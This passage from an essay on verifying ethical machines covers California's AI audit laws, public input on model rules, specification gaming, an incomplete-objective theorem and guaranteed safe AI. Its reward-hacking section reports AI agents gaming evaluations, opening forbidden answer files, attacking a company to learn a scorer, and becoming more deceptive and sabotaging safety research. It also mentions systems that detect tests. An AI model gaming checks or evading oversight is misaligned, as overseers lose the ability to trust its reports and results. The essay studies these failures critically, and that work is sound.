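An independent audit can succeed without anyone asking whether the rules themselves are adequate. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor's standard is therefore the law, and the auditor need not question either the law or the company's own policy.

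Another California law requires large developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who checks compliance would partly be checking whether a company does what the company itself wrote. This is valuable because a published promise means little if nobody checks it, but a developer that promises less will find it easier to comply.

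SB 813 also requires a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating some auditors as "independent verification organisations", with expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the right metrics for doing so. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Such an organisation could conclude that a company's framework overlooks a serious danger, which is much closer to validation. The benchmarks then need validating too, and this regress stops at the agency's decision about whom to designate.

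An earlier draft would have left more of that judgement to the state. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a new commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed them. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit either. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. A completed audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it does not settle the case. MLex (2026) quotes an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who sees the two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements.

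Both laws include rules to protect the auditor's independence. Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors by 2029 and bars them from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. The auditor must also sign a statement that the audit followed the law's provisions, which an auditor could do honestly even if the company had poor values.

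The provisions on representation are weaker. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It must consult others, including consumer, labour and civil-society groups, only "as appropriate", so a patient who would have to live with an AI system has no guaranteed place.

### When developers ask the public

Some AI developers have asked the public about the rules for their models before any law required it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", trained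 a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. As a result of the exercise, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

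The researchers had to make many decisions between collecting the votes and training the model. They removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, combined similar ones, and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. They also favoured statements with support across different groups of voters, which excluded the questions that divide people most. Those are the important questions for a priority ordering, because it is already clear without a vote that a model should be helpful.

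OpenAI looked more directly for disagreements with its rules, the Model Spec. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it compared the document with how over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes and declined or postponed others.

This resembles one round of reflective equilibrium between a company and a sample of its public, and it is better than asking people to approve a long document they have not tested. But OpenAI chose the requests, the participants and the changes, and participants could not appeal when it rejected a suggestion. A developer can learn from consultations like these, but it still decides what to do with the results.

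### Reasons, appeals and revisions

None of these groups can serve as the final standard. Hospitals and health insurers have a similar problem, because they must choose which treatments to fund although people disagree about what is fair. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Norman Daniels, who had developed wide reflective equilibrium, and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that such decisions are legitimate if the decision-makers publish them with their reasons, if fair-minded people could accept those reasons as relevant, if the decisions can be appealed and revised, and if somebody enforces these conditions.

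Asking for the reasons behind ALMI's rules exposes a fault. The robot respects a refusal for one minute because a four-minute ban conflicted with the fire-alarm rule. A resident could fairly reply that this engineering reason has nothing to do with how long her refusal ought to count, and that the team could have kept the four minutes and made an exception for fires. If the team had only asked her to approve the finished rules, she would have seen "1 minute" without the reasoning she could have disputed.

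The reviewers also need enough independence to reject the rules. The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on every question, perhaps sincerely, but agreement from someone inside the project is weak evidence. It helps if reviewers' pay does not depend on the result, as under SB 813, although an auditor may still want next year's contract. It would help more if someone other than the developer chose the reviewers. For ALMI, a patients' organisation could choose people who have fallen at home, including some who refused an ambulance and were glad they did, and some who regretted it.

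Revising a rule requires evidence of what the robot did. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", which would record the steps of a robot's ethical reasoning, much as a flight recorder stores data about a flight. If a night went badly, an investigator could use the record to establish whether ALMI misheard the user or followed its rule exactly. If it followed the rule, the people who approved the rule would review it in light of a case they had not considered. Engineers would then have to verify any changed version, which is one good use of automatic tools.

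People can dispute this procedure too, so the regress remains, but it moves to a question they may find easier to agree on. Two families who will never agree about how long a robot should respect a refusal might still agree that neither the manufacturer nor the other family should decide alone, and that either family can reopen the matter after an accident.

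## What happens when a system optimises against an incomplete specification?

Revising a rule after an accident is reasonable when accidents are rare and happen by chance. This is the case for the remaining gap in ALMI's fall rule, which lets the robot leave a confused user on the floor if she refuses help. The gap matters only when such a user falls, stays awake and says no, and nothing in the robot's program makes that more likely.

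Suppose, though, that the manufacturer pays for every ambulance call and trains the robot to keep calls low. The robot has to ask a fallen user whether she wants help, and the training favours whichever wording leads to the fewest calls. "Are you hurt? I can get someone" might lead to a call most of the time. "Do you want strangers to take you to hospital?" would probably lead to far fewer, so the robot would end up asking that. It would obey every rule, including the ban on calling without assent, but fallen users would be left on the floor much more often.

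An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, called its objective. If exploiting a gap in the rules raises the score, the search tends to find that gap, even if the system would almost never have reached it by chance. A gap that doesn't affect the score is no more dangerous in an optimiser than in any other system.

### Rules that filter a planner's output

The uncrewed aircraft's agent does very little searching because it only compares up to four landing sites that another component supplies. The risk from a gap in its policy therefore depends on how that component finds the sites. If a simple routine lists the nearest fields, a plan that exploits a gap reaches the agent only by accident. But if an optimiser searches thousands of plans for the fastest or cheapest, the ethical rules filter its output, and the search can find plans that exploit a gap and pass the filter.

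Suppose, using invented numbers, that a language model drafts 1,000 messages for the health app that urges a man to stop smoking, and that 900 are honest and 100 are manipulative. A classifier, a program that labels the messages, passes all the honest ones and catches 95 percent of the manipulative ones, so about five of those get through. If the app picks at random from the 905 messages that pass, the chance of a manipulative one is about 0.6 percent.

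Now let the app send the most persuasive message that passes, and suppose that every manipulative message is more persuasive than every honest one. The app then sends a manipulative message whenever at least one gets through. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the probability of that is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

In both versions, the classifier is equally accurate and the engineers could prove that the app never sends a message labelled as manipulative. Real figures would be less extreme, because some honest messages would also be very persuasive. But whenever the mislabelled messages tend to score higher, choosing the top scorer makes them more common among those sent.

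### Meeting the letter of an objective

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the standard definition of this behaviour. A system games its specification when it satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. They compared it to a student who copies homework to get a good mark, and to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too.

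The early examples came from simple learning programs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells one in which a boat in a virtual race drives in circles collecting bonus items and never finishes. The program tried many movements, and training reinforced the ones that scored well, so it did not need to understand the race or its designers.

Even a system that takes no actions can game its specification. Rogero also cites a study of programs trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The programs learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. This improved their scores on those hospitals' scans, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

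The smart home failed differently in the fire. It kept people inside because its rules prohibited the evacuation, not because doing so earned it a higher score. More searching would not have made that outcome any more likely.

### Yudkowsky's argument

A boat that drives in circles does no harm, but a much more powerful optimiser might. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He argued that human values have more than one component whose loss alone would destroy nearly all the value of the outcome, though he did not claim this of every component.

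One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A mind that had almost all human values but did not mind repetition might work out the best possible experience and then spend its resources replaying it forever. Every moment would be excellent by most of our standards, yet most people would regard such a future as a terrible waste. He has also compared values to a telephone number, since getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to the person they wanted.

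The argument assumes that the optimiser is strong enough to reshape the world and that nobody can correct it. Muehlhauser and Helm also begin an essay on machine ethics by assuming that a self-improving AI might become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals. This assumption does not hold for a care robot that somebody can unplug. The argument also needs a reason for the optimiser to reduce the values its goal leaves out rather than ignore them. Competition for resources can be that reason, as a small example shows.

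### A care home with 100 hours

A care home has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends x hours on medical tasks and y hours on conversation with residents. Suppose the true value of a week to the residents is √x + √y, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. At first, the home spends 25 hours on each and wastes the other 50. The managers then install a scheduling program and set it to maximise x, because medical tasks are easy to count.

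Suppose the program uses the wasted hours first and takes hours away from conversation only when it has no others left.

| Schedule | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 25 | 10.0 |
| No hours wasted | 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| As much medical time as possible | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| The same, with a rule that y is at least 1 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Best possible | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

At first the program does a lot of good, and a trial that ended at 75 hours would suggest that the managers had chosen a sensible objective. After that, x continues to rise while the true value falls, and by the end the residents are no better off than at the start.

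The managers then add a rule that residents must get at least one hour of conversation, and engineers prove that the program obeys it. The rule helps, because the first hour is worth a lot. But the program can fully comply while cutting conversation to exactly one hour, and when it does, the value ends at 10.9, far below the 13.7 it reached earlier.

A higher minimum would work better. With a minimum of 25 hours the program would stop at 13.7, and with a minimum of 50 it would reach the best schedule. But to choose the minimum, the managers must know how much conversation is worth compared with medical care, and they left that out of the objective.

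Whoever writes the rule must also know what else to protect. Suppose that the home also spends time on outings, that z hours of outings add √z to the true value, and that the home starts with 25 hours for each of the three activities, for a value of 15. A proved rule guarantees at least 25 hours of conversation. The program maximises medical hours and ends with 75 hours of medical tasks, 25 of conversation and no outings, for a value of 13.7. Because the rule protects conversation, the program takes the time from outings, and the residents are worse off than before the program was installed.

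### When leaving something out does unlimited damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes that people care about. True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. People give a robot a "proxy", an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

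If the world reaches a stable state under such a robot, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not yet be stable.

This need not be a disaster. In the care home the floor is zero hours, so the value cannot fall below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when the damage can be as large as one likes:

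{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u
⇔ for every u, every proxy and every omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough

"Compact" means roughly that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The floor matters just as much. Suppose y is the home's bank balance, which can go below zero, and the true value is √x + y. Starting from (100, 0), the program could borrow 300 to raise x to 400, which would make the value 20 − 300 = −280. With unlimited credit, the value would keep falling.

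The theorem also covers a case in which the omission is harmless. If the true value of the care home's week were x + y, an hour of medical care could fully replace an hour of conversation. Maximising x alone would then raise the value from 50 to 100 without ever lowering it. The danger of an incomplete objective therefore depends partly on whether people would give up one good thing entirely to get more of another, and for most of the things they care about, they probably wouldn't.

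### How fragile is it?

The theorem supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, but it covers only values that are left out. Including a value with the wrong weight can do much less harm. If the managers had told their program to maximise 2√x + √y, which counts medical care double, it would have chosen 80 hours of medical tasks and 20 of conversation. The true value would be 13.4, only 5 percent below the best possible, while leaving conversation out puts it 29 percent below. A contributor to an online discussion, *On the fragility of values*, similarly argued that values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them all out, and that the fragility lies in defining them.

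Another contributor to the discussion observed that people can produce a great deal of something without maximising it. The modern world emits a lot of carbon dioxide, for example, without trying to maximise it. Similarly, a program that maximises medical tasks might keep some conversation because nurses learn about symptoms by chatting. This weakens the argument, since not every omitted value falls to its minimum. But the program would keep only as much conversation as helps with the medical tasks, and it would drop even that if a sensor could detect the symptoms faster.

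Katja Grace raised a more serious objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look human, yet programs trained on photographs generate convincing faces without omitting features such as the nose. Machines might learn human values in the same way, with errors too small to matter. If so, the conclusion about disaster would not follow, even though value is complex.

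One reply to Grace's objection is that an image generator produces typical faces. When researchers search for the image that a recognition program scores highest as a face, they can end up with a pattern that no person would call a face. Small errors in a learned standard may therefore do little harm when a system imitates ordinary cases but a lot when it searches for extreme ones. Grace's objection seems strong against the claim that any error is fatal, but it is weaker against the claim that errors do more harm as optimisation becomes stronger. The second claim is the one that matters for a filter that checks a planner's output.

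### Agents that take the shortcut

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score often comes from automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task, which researchers usually call reward hacking.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 that cheating by models had made one of its main measurements unreliable. The measurement is a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got very different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

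| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

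The specification in these tasks was a set of tests, and the model often passed them. The tests alone cannot show whether it had the ability they were supposed to measure, because that depends on what counts as a legitimate solution. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task disallows. Only the bugs are gaps in the specification, since a model that uses a disallowed strategy is breaking an existing rule.

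Agents' interest in how a task is scored can also lead them away from the task. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, the reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents take such shortcuts. Nine agents were given hard assignments in ten categories. In most of the assignments, the agent could find a clue that led to a planted answer. An agent that noticed the clue was counted as cheating only if it then opened the answer. In one task, an agent had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the agent's ability, and a leftover log revealed where a colleague's designs were. After seven failed attempts, Claude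 Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action.

The average rate of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. Most of the assignments did not list forbidden actions, because people who hire someone for a job usually don't list them either. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents respect a norm that isn't written in the task.

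Phan and colleagues found that stating the norm in the assignments, with sentences such as "Don't cheat!", could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. For one model, a reminder to submit its own work increased the rate of cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test with shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, also found that warnings did not work reliably. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked 80 percent of the time both with the original prompt and after a request not to cheat. A request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 percent.

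### Why the rates differ so much

Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero in Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the highest rate was 13.9 percent. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rate of 76.1 percent in *BAITBENCH*, the highest of seven agents. The new version alone probably does not explain the difference, because the two tests offer different temptations and define cheating differently. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), advises against pooling such figures, since each depends on the task and on the software around the model.

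The newest results come from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the figures for several models, three of which Phan and colleagues had also tested.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
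| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

In both tests, the Claude model cheated far less often than the other two, so the differences between models are probably real even if the exact rates are not comparable. The lowest rate Fakti.bg reports is 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so frequent cheating does not seem to be an unavoidable result of building a capable agent. However, Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. The solver that checks rules against a list of concerns has a similar limit, because a good result covers only the concerns somebody thought to list.

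It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero describes the results as mixed, despite writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which warns of disaster from advanced AI. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found one company's models to be an exception. Another study found the opposite. There is slightly better evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while a version of it with further reinforcement learning had the highest rate, 13.9 percent. This comparison covers one family of models and may not hold for others.

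### Treating the objective as a clue

One proposed way to make an incomplete objective less dangerous is for the system to treat it as evidence of what people want instead of a complete statement. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They imagine a designer who writes an objective for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and does not mention lava because there is none where the robot trains. An ordinary optimiser would later cross lava whenever that was the shortest route. Their robot takes into account that the designer wrote the objective for places without lava, so it goes around lava because it is uncertain whether the designer would want it to cross.

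The care home's program could do something similar. Suppose it assigns a probability p that conversation counts as well, and maximises the expected value, √x + p√y. If p is 50 percent, it chooses 80 hours of medical tasks and 20 of conversation, for a true value of 13.4. If p is only 10 percent, it allots just under an hour to conversation, and the true value is 10.9, about the same as with the proved rule. If the program doesn't include the possibility that conversation counts, p is zero and it allots no time to conversation.

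Uncertainty therefore helps most when somebody has already given the system a good list of things that might matter. Learning the objective from people does not guarantee such a list, because a learned objective can also overlook side effects (*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, 2022). A system that instead avoids everything its designers did not mention might hardly move in a home full of unfamiliar objects.

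### Optimising less

Another approach is to search less hard. The care home would have done well if its program had stopped at 75 hours of medical care, but setting a target does not ensure a good result. A program told to provide at least 75 hours could meet the target, provide no conversation and waste the other 25 hours, for a true value of 8.7.

Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful version in *Quantilizers* (2016). The system starts with a collection of ordinarily safe actions, such as those people usually take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Any harm is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be if the system picked at random from the whole collection. Suppose the health app picks at random from the most persuasive 10 percent of the messages that pass its filter. That leaves about 90 messages, five of them manipulative, so the risk is about 5.5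 percent. This is ten times the risk of picking at random from all the messages that pass, but much lower than 99.4 percent.

The bound helps only if the collection is already safe enough, and an app that sends many messages will still send some bad ones. A company would also have to accept messages that persuade fewer people, while its competitors might not.

A related proposal limits what the system may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, and its objective values the others correctly, then any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. Under this restriction, the care home's program would leave conversation at 25 hours and stop at 13.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Proving that a system obeys the rule "change nothing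 else" would require a definition of everything else.

### Repairing the objective again and again

Developers mostly rely on correcting the objective when it goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this practice some theoretical support. In their model, people look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Each new proxy should include the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the care home at (75, 25), an extra hour adds about 0.06 to the value of medical care or 0.10 to the value of conversation. The managers should therefore tell the program to maximise y, the hours of conversation, for a while, and change the proxy again as the split approaches 50 hours each.

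This works under demanding conditions. The people must see what is happening to the attributes they left out, and the robot must not change the world faster than they can react, interfere with their corrections, or destroy anything for no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without that last condition, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. Some losses are also permanent, since restoring conversation next week does not help a resident who has died by then.

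Evidence is mixed on whether fixing a specification stops systems from exploiting it. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce reward hacking, but also describes agents that looked for another loophole after developers had closed one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to get it, mostly on the hardest problems.

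The repair worked, since the models tried to cheat and could not. But it did not remove their tendency to look for a gap, and the next environment may be less secure. Gui believes the models learned this habit from earlier training environments in which the answer did leak. If so, a gap can still lead models to try to cheat after someone has closed it.

Reward hacking may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which a model that learned to reward hack became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable reduced this effect. This method, called inoculation prompting, does not fix the incomplete specification, and researchers do not fully understand why it works.

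### How far the comparison holds

A verified ethical machine has several advantages over these agents. A language model can disregard an instruction in its prompt not to cheat, and the measurements show that models often do. The aircraft's agent cannot disregard its policy, because the policy is part of the program that selects the plan and the proof covers that program. Much of the recent evidence is about disobedience, which verification is good at preventing. Only the evidence about unwritten norms and exploitable tests applies to a system that provably obeys its rules.

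An agent that chooses among a few supplied plans also gains nothing from a gap in its specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes a robot that maximises one objective and can sacrifice everything else for it. A house that decides whether to turn on the lights is very different from such a robot. Every rule set is incomplete and many work tolerably well, so the theorem does not show that every incomplete rule set leads to disaster.

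The comparison holds when something outside the verified part is optimising. The optimiser can be a planner, as in the health app, or the training that taught the care robot how to ask its question. The problem is most severe for "guaranteed safe AI" proposals, which would prove safety properties of far more powerful systems. A company can also be the optimiser. If ALMI's manufacturer tries several versions of the rules and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints, it may end up with the version that does most harm to people who cannot complain.

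An engineer can check for this by asking how a plan that the rules wrongly allow could help the system reach its goal, score well in training or benefit its maker. The answer can change while the rules stay the same. Suppose ALMI works well for a year with a planner that considers ten plans at a time, and an update then lets it search a million. The proof that its filter obeys the fall rule still holds, but the year of good behaviour is now much weaker evidence that ALMI will behave well, because the old planner may never have proposed the plans that the new one will find.

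## What is verified compliance worth as evidence?

A proof has value even though verified systems can go wrong, as the earlier examples show. The proof about ALMI's filter, for instance, still holds after the change of planner, because it never depended on which plans the planner proposed.

### What a proof does better than a test

Suppose a care robot's decision depends on 20 facts, each true or false, and the robot does the wrong thing in exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations. Ten thousand tests on random combinations would have about a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake, and engineers would need more than three million tests for a 95 percent chance. A model checker goes through every combination, so it would find the mistake.

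Real-world tests also provide only limited evidence of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They write that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This inference is weak, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without one. The conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

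A proof also narrows the search for a fault. Suppose a smart home keeps people inside during a fire. If its developers have already proved that the program applies its rules correctly, they don't need to check the code and can look for the mistake in the rules, in the description of the situation, or in what people expected.

When a property fails, the model checker prints a run that violates it, and engineers can replay the same events after the repair.

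Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello made an ambitious case for proof in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). They wanted robots to take only permissible actions and to meet all their obligations, except in cases of ties or conflicts. They also wanted the robot, or a system overseeing it, to be able to prove that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden, with each proof explained in ordinary English.

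Explanations based on proofs make a policy easier to dispute. If a robot's proof that it may leave a woman on the floor relies on the premise "she was responsive and did not assent", her daughter can see what to challenge. A robot controlled by a language model can also explain why it left her, but its explanation may have little to do with how it reached the decision.

People who don't trust each other can use proofs too. A program that checks proofs may be only a few hundred lines long, so a regulator or a rival company can inspect it without understanding the system or how anyone found the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could check what the others were doing.

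### Does it matter why a machine obeys?

Even if the rules were right and a machine obeyed them in every case, Immanuel Kant would still have asked why it obeyed. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child he could cheat, because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. For Kant, an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right.

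In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. In Mill's view, the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer.

If Mill is right, perhaps only conduct matters for machines. A robot that calls an ambulance for a woman on the floor doesn't have to care about her. An uncrewed aircraft has no self-interest to overcome, and nobody wanted to give it moral credit, so it would be odd to deny it any. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected that an autonomous weapon could never act for the right reasons. That may be a reason not to build such weapons, but it can't help an engineer choose between two of them, because it applies equally to a weapon with perfect rules and one with terrible rules.

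But the shopkeeper's motive matters in practice, because he would start to cheat if honesty stopped being profitable. His record of fair prices is therefore poor evidence of how he will treat a tourist who will never come back. Likewise, even if we don't credit a machine with motives, something causes it to comply, and we need to know whether that cause will still operate in other conditions.

James Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its design makes it behave well without considering right and wrong. One of his examples is a cash machine that pays out the correct amount. An explicit ethical agent, in his classification, uses ethical considerations to choose what to do.

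An explicit agent isn't necessarily better than an implicit one. Few people would want a cash machine to deliberate about honesty, for example. But Dennis and Fisher think explicit agents are needed because designers increasingly can't work out in advance what the ethical action would be in each situation a machine might encounter.

The uncrewed aircraft with its four principles is an explicit agent. Its policy causes its choices, although it doesn't act from duty in Kant's sense, and a proof can establish that those choices follow the policy in every run of the model. This partly answers the practical worry about the shopkeeper, because the aircraft will keep following its principles when they become inconvenient, unless somebody changes the program.

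### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a test of conduct alone in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In this moral Turing test, a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Because a machine might fail by being noticeably better than the person, they also considered a version in which the judge reads pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge doesn't choose it significantly more often than the person.

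Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, object that such a test relies too much on imitation, which can serve bad ends even when nobody notices any bias. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

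Repeating the laboratory test would only have made the cars look more reliable. A model checker could have taken the engine software, a model of the engine and the property "emissions stay below the limit". It should then have found a run in which the car exceeded the limit on an ordinary road, assuming the company handed over the software its cars actually used.

Arnold and Scheutz regard verification as the ideal way to evaluate an ethical machine. They use the word more broadly than a logician would, to mean a transparent set of principles, rules, inferences and plans from which people can predict what the machine will do. This makes the design accountable, because people can trace a bad decision to its source. They also learn more from it about how the machine will act in new situations than they would from a good score on a moral Turing test. But a machine with terrible rules is just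 as predictable, and a judge who only watches conduct may notice a wrong that the rules don't cover. Evaluators therefore have good reason to both verify a machine's design and observe its conduct.

Machines that keep learning are harder to predict. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a car that gradually "unlearns" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognising them makes it slow down and arrive later. If engineers had proved that the car slows down for every pedestrian it recognises, the proof would still hold after the car stopped recognising the ones at junctions.

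Arnold and Scheutz therefore want to prevent the machine's learning from changing its ethical principles or its interpretation of words such as "child" and "pain". They propose a protected component for machines whose workings people only partly understand. This component would regularly put the machine into simulated situations and compare its decisions with the principles. They accept that this is less than verification. The tests also work only if the machine can't tell the simulation from the real world, and Volkswagen's engineers exploited that weakness.

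### Guaranteed safe AI

The proofs about the aircraft and the care robots concern small decision-making components. Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable guarantees for AI systems that may be more capable than people. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what its builders are unsure of.
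- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

This is still the relation M ⊨ φ, but M now has to include much of the system's surroundings, and the guarantee may be probabilistic. Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

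Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing could give enough confidence in such systems. They note that OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

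The analogy is encouraging, but harm is much harder to define than collapse. Suppose the specification forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on the user's health, job and family, so the world model would have to include them. The engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about borderline cases.

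One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". That phrase would not settle the hardest question for ALMI's team, which is what the robot should do when a confused woman on the floor refuses help. She might suffer harm if the robot leaves her there, or if it brings strangers into her home against her will.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways round the difficulty of defining harm, and admit that each has problems. Engineers can replace harm with something measurable, but a powerful optimiser may find cases where the measure doesn't match the actual harm. A program can learn the specification from people's behaviour, but even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several sets of preferences. Engineers can also avoid defining harm by imposing a deliberately strict rule, such as one that gives the system no incentive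 to affect the outside world, but this may prevent useful work.

The proposal also calls for specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A robot told to keep the risk of injury below a set limit can stop once it has done so, while one told to make people as safe as possible always has more to do. This removes some of the pressure that led the care home's scheduling program to cut hours of conversation. But somebody still has to set the limit, and the proposal says society should ideally do so by collective deliberation.

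### Will the proofs reach the real world?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve biological and social processes too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a good model, people would have to measure the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

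One of their replies is that a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. Suppose the system provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

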